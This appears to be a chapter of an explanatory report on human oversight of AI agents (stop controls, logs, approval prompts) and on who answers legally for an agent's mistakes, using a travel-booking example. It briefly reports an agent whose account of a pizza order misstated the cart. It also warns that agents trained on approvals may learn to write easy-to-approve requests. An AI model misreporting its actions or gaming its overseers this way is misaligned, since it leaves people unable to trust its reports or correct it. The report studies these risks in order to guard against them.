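Even a good stop control is of limited use when an agent acts faster than a person can react. If an agent takes an action every three seconds and a person needs half a minute to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will take ten more actions in that time, as many as the whole Vienna trip took. This is another reason to have the agent pause before the ticket purchase instead of relying on the traveller to interrupt it.

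Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. In step 7 of the Vienna trip, the agent reserved the cheaper hotel and then cancelled the first one. If the traveller had stopped it between those two actions, she would have had two rooms. The software should therefore list what is reserved, paid for and unfinished whenever the agent stops, and block the agent's card until someone has looked at the list. If the agent has given instructions to other agents, the software also has to stop any that are still working on them.

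### Logs and what people make of them

After a task, an overseer can read the trajectory, but she should know whether it is a record of what the software did or the agent's description of it. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants used an agent to order a pizza with side dishes. According to the agent's text, it had added three items to the cart. He believed this, but the browser showed only two. Hossain and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem by recording the tool calls and their effects, and it never uses the agent's account.

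A complete record can still be hard to read. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because the groups were small. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Similarly, a traveller might trust her agent's choice because it compared 40 hotels, without noticing that it searched the wrong week.

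Logs are more useful when the reader has a particular question. An inspector could compare the agent's summary with the raw record on a sample of trips, or list every purchase over 500 euros. If each entry records which version of the agent made it, she can also look for changes over months that she couldn't see in a single trajectory.

Mitchell and colleagues propose checking the overseers too. An organisation can plant known errors among the agent's actions, much as Hutchison and colleagues did with code suggestions, and count how many its staff catch. It can also look for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are a form of workplace surveillance. Staff who know that managers time their reviews may also wait longer before clicking without checking more carefully.

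### Making actions easier to undo

A person has less to approve when an agent takes fewer irreversible actions. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. A delay can also help with some irreversible actions. If the travel agent's email to the client waits ten minutes in an outbox, the traveller can still delete it.

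Reversibility sometimes costs money. In the earlier example, a flexible fare cost 500 euros and a non-refundable one 430. If the only concern is that the agent might book the wrong flight, the extra 70 euros is worth paying only when more than about 16 percent of its bookings are wrong (70/430). The two minutes a traveller would spend checking the booking are worth much less than 70 euros. For a file, a backup is usually better than asking someone to check each change, since a backup that the agent can't reach costs little and protects against mistakes nobody noticed at the time.

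### Approving each action or being able to intervene

Some people regard approval of each action as a necessary safeguard because nobody can stop a payment that has already gone through, and an agent can't be relied on to recognise when it should ask. Approval also leaves a record of who agreed to which action, which matters when somebody later has to answer for it.

Anthropic's February study takes the opposite view, arguing that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Its August experiment supports the criticism of constant approval, which stopped only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. But the experiment doesn't show that people intervene well. To do so, someone who has let an agent run for 40 minutes has to notice that something is wrong, understand why and act in time.

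Mitchell and colleagues think oversight gets harder the more people rely on agents. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation erodes the skills its operators need when it fails. An employee who hasn't booked a trip herself for two years may no longer notice an impossible connection. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewing related actions in batches.

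They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a real difference, but much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. How the skills of people who oversee agents change over several years is still unknown.

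The disagreement over approval is narrower than it sounds, because the case for requiring it is strongest for irreversible actions and the case against it is strongest for the hundreds of small ones. For the Vienna trip, the agent could reasonably ask the traveller to approve the plan and, later, the purchase of the non-refundable ticket, while software limits and a classifier handle the rest. Her employer should be careful about using her answers to train the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count a tired person's approval as success, the agent may learn to write requests that are easy to approve.

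## Who answers for an automated decision or action

An approval prompt records who agreed to an action, but that doesn't settle who has to pay if the action was a mistake. Suppose the travel-booking agent buys a non-refundable 560-euro ticket to Vienna for the wrong week. The traveller, her employer, the company that sells the agent and the developer of the model inside it may each think somebody else should bear the loss.

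European law regulates automated decisions about people, rankings on online platforms and certain risky uses of AI, and it leaves most purchases to ordinary contract law. It has no separate rules for agents, so an agent can fall under several of these rules or almost none. The traveller works in Manchester, outside the EU, so suppose her employer is an Irish company that has to follow EU law.

### When a score counts as a decision

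Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

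SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that this rule did not cover its predictive model because the model only produced a score for others to act on. The case involved a woman whom the court papers call OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also told her that its customers made the decisions.

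In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. People have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The bank generally couldn't provide this information because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide it because it would not be treated as having made a decision, so OQ would have had no one to demand an explanation from.

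Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. A score therefore doesn't always count as a decision. If a lender treats it as one of ten considerations and often overrules it, Article 22 may not apply to the agency. So a company that sells scores has to know how its customers use them.

The same reasoning could apply to a copilot. Suppose a copilot recommends whether to approve each business trip request, and a manager makes the decision. If she follows the recommendation nearly every time, an employee could argue that the copilot makes the decision. Under existing guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a review that is only a formality doesn't count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. The SCHUFA case involved two separate companies,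 so it doesn't settle how often a manager must disagree with her own software for the decision to count as hers. An employer that tests its staff for automation bias might produce useful evidence on this question, some of which could be used against the employer.

Article 22 of the GDPR is a poor fit for an agent that buys a traveller the wrong plane ticket. The purchase has legal effects, but the article mainly targets decisions that evaluate a person, such as whether she will repay a loan, and choosing between two flights hardly evaluates the traveller. The article would apply more clearly if the agent refused to book her trip because it predicted she would cancel. Even if it did cover the wrong ticket, a right to contest the purchase wouldn't make the airline refund it.

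Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed a change that AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes as a move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, reports that member states dropped the change from a draft of their first compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary by a Turkish law firm, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), mentions no change to Article 22 and adds that negotiations must wait until the European Parliament adopts its position. For now, the article applies as the Court interpreted it. Britain has already loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act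 2025.

### Duties on rankings

The order of flights on a travel site rarely affects anyone as much as a refused loan. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers rankings on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms, except small firms, to explain the main parameters of their recommendation engines in plain language. They must name the most important criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have to change those parameters.

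Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them as very large. At least once a year they must assess systemic risks, including how their recommendation engines affect elections, public debate and users' well-being, and they must act to reduce those risks. They also need independent audits. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommendation engine that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The usual example is a chronological feed.

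Naming the parameters is much less informative than publishing the weights. A site could truthfully explain that bookings matter more than clicks, but the traveller in the earlier example still couldn't work out why flight B came before flight A, because the order depended on how much more bookings mattered. Auditors and regulators can demand more detail than she can.

The protection is also weaker if an agent reads the page for her, because she never sees the explanation or the switch that turns off profiling. The agent then chooses among the flights itself, and if its provider doesn't run an online platform, Article 27 doesn't require the provider to explain how the agent chooses.

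### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers all the systems in this comparison. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

However, the heaviest duties depend much more on what people use a system for than on how independently it acts. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits, but not booking travel. The booking agent would probably become high-risk if the employer also used it to evaluate employees' performance or to allocate foreign assignments based on employees' past behaviour.

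An agent with a company card can therefore carry fewer duties than a credit-scoring model that never acts. This is defensible, since a refused loan is more likely to change someone's life than a wasted ticket. But the list works best for agents with a narrow purpose. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then sort job applications, and the second task could bring in duties that nobody prepared for.

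Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A coding agent with a stop button and clear approval prompts could appear to meet many of these requirements, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands despite such prompts. Anyone checking compliance will need to test whether people catch mistakes, as well as whether the controls exist.

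For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 of the Act requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A new compliance assessment is generally required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented don't count.

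It is unclear how this applies to an agent with memory. Suppose the provider of a high-risk agent documents that the agent will write notes after each task, and one of those notes later leads the agent to treat some applicants unfairly. The provider planned the note-taking but not that note. Nobody could run such an agent if every unexpected note required a new assessment, but if planning the note-taking covered everything the agent might learn from it, the agent could come to behave very differently from the version that passed the assessment. A sensible provider would also document limits on the agent's behaviour and reassess it whenever regular tests showed that it had crossed them.

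None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Parliament voted to delay them by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), a Greek news report. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those that serve as safety components in products already covered by EU safety law. The delay is meant to allow time for technical standards and support measures. The law delaying the duties was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

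Other parts of the Act do apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to supply technical documentation to companies that build on those models. Since August 2026, providers of systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This disclosure requirement could matter when the travel agent exchanges emails with the client in Vienna.

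### What a company's chatbot said

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI comes from a small claims tribunal in Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the site ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

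In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

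The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company that blames its agent would probably fail too. The Vienna ticket is a different case, though. Moffatt relied on information from the airline's own software, whereas the mistake with the Vienna ticket came from the traveller's side, and the airline sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about trading software, is closer to that situation. After a fault on a cryptocurrency trading platform, programs carried out trades at roughly 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and believed, because his program could only follow the rules he had written. No programmer writes the rule a language model uses to pick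 a flight, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge matters instead.

Companies are also in dispute over agents' access to websites. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent Comet didn't identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity has argued more generally that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web content for a user. The outcome of these disputes will affect which shops an agent can visit, but it won't settle who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

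### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Each of the four parties had some control over the purchase.

| | What others could ask them to answer for | A likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Giving unclear dates, or approving a ticket without checking it | Her dates were clear, or the prompt didn't show the week |
| Employer | The price of the ticket, and giving the agent a card without enough limits | It relied on what the provider promised |
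| Agent provider | Faulty software, a missing date check or misleading claims about reliability | The contract limits its liability, or the employer switched off approval |
| Model developer | Poor documentation, or a known fault it didn't disclose | It supplied a general model and didn't design the booking system |

The employer will probably pay first, because the airline received a proper order and a valid payment and had no reason to suspect a mistake. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, explicitly allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The EU lets consumers cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover flights or purchases by companies.

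The employer could try to recover the money from the traveller, but many legal systems limit what employees owe for ordinary mistakes. Her approval would matter most if the prompt had clearly shown the wrong date. If it had shown only "Buy the flight via Frankfurt for 560 euros", she could fairly say she never agreed to the wrong week.

The employer's claim against the agent provider would depend on the contract between them. The employer would have a good case if the provider had promised to check each booking against the request, but might get nothing if the provider had promised only to supply the software "as is". A lawyer would cost more than a single wasted ticket. But a company that wastes 100 tickets a year should negotiate, before signing, who bears such losses and who keeps the records needed to prove them.

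The EU's new product liability rules won't help with the ticket, because they cover injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not money lost on a bad purchase. If the agent had wiped the traveller's family photographs, she might have a claim. The rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for a defect without being at fault. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

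The employer would find it harder to claim against the model developer. It may have no contract with the developer and would need to show that the model caused the mistake, rather than the provider's instructions, a badly described tool or a note in the agent's memory. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as a joint product of the platform, which can't anticipate every use, and its customer, which can't inspect how the model works. If several agents handled the trip, someone would also have to trace the wrong date through their messages.

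### Guidance written for agents

Raji and Bashir found only one formal framework written specifically for agentic AI, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary. An employer could cite it as evidence of having been careful, but it gives nobody a right to compensation.

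In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers how agents connect with other systems, how to secure them, and how they can prove their identity and permissions. NIST doesn't regulate companies, so its standards are voluntary, but they can become legally binding if a contract or law requires compliance. They could also become hard to avoid in practice, for example if airlines refused agents without an approved form of identification.

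CSIS proposes that American defence agencies record, before buying a system, what it can start on its own, what needs approval, and whether its developers, its operators, their commanders or the institution will be responsible when it acts. CSIS worries that the military might buy a simple planning assistant and later be unable to tell whether staff officers or the software should answer for a flawed decision. A travel department could write a similar one-page record before giving an agent a payment card.

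### What developers disclose

Anyone trying to assign responsibility needs to know how a provider tested its agent, but in most cases the public can't find out. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents in their Index and found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields.

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
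| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products | 42 of 96 (44%) |

No results from the developer's own safety tests were found for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders was found for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a document describing a system's capabilities and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just its model. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

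A developer may have done testing even where the Index has an empty field, because Staufer and colleagues used only public material and only four developers sent substantive corrections. Business customers may also receive test results privately. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested its system's security, but doesn't publish the method or the results. The Index describes conditions at the end of 2025, before some of the AI Act's duties took effect. Still, the traveller can't rely on documents that only the provider and perhaps her employer have seen.

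The Index also found that 21 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Business platforms generally left this to their customers. Only seven agents published stable technical details that let a website recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. If the airline can't tell that an agent placed the order, it can't apply extra checks, and its records will show only that somebody bought a ticket.

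### New management or a named person

Inside an organisation, responsibility depends on managers as well as the law. For *Agentic AI at Scale*, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches". Sixty-nine percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed.

Those who agreed mostly pointed to autonomy, speed and scale. Jai Ganesh of the technology company Harman argued that a manager can leave many limits unstated and trust an employee's judgement, but an agent needs explicit rules and thresholds, which are hard to get right. For example, the travel agent might have cancelled the dentist's appointment. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, said that companies didn't design their current procedures for the speed of AI and need new ones to trace and interrupt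 its decisions. Franziska Weindauer of TÜV AI.Lab, a German testing organisation, added that a single check before deployment isn't enough.

The other side fears that new frameworks will let people avoid blame. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, said that managers already delegate to staff whose decisions they can't fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai said that governance starts with naming who is responsible, rather than with a framework, and noted that society already governs fast, complex and opaque systems such as nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation.

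Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question, which implies that an agent can be held accountable. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF rejected that premise, saying that the people who make and deploy the software are responsible for what it does. Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere seems to have been on the other side, but he also pointed out that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system. The percentages therefore exaggerate how much the experts disagree about who should answer for an agent. They also summarize the opinions of a selected panel and are not evidence about which management methods work.

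Shah's examples support the majority more than he suggests. Aviation does hold named people accountable, but it also has flight recorders, licences and independent accident investigators, which regulators developed because ordinary management wasn't enough. Dias's comparison with staff has a similar weakness, because an employee who misreads a date wastes one ticket, while an update to an agent can introduce the same mistake into every booking overnight.

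The minority is right that none of this requires a new kind of responsible party. The travel company could name one manager to answer for the booking agent, but she would be there only to take the blame unless she had the authority to restrict the agent's card and switch it off, and access to records of what it did.
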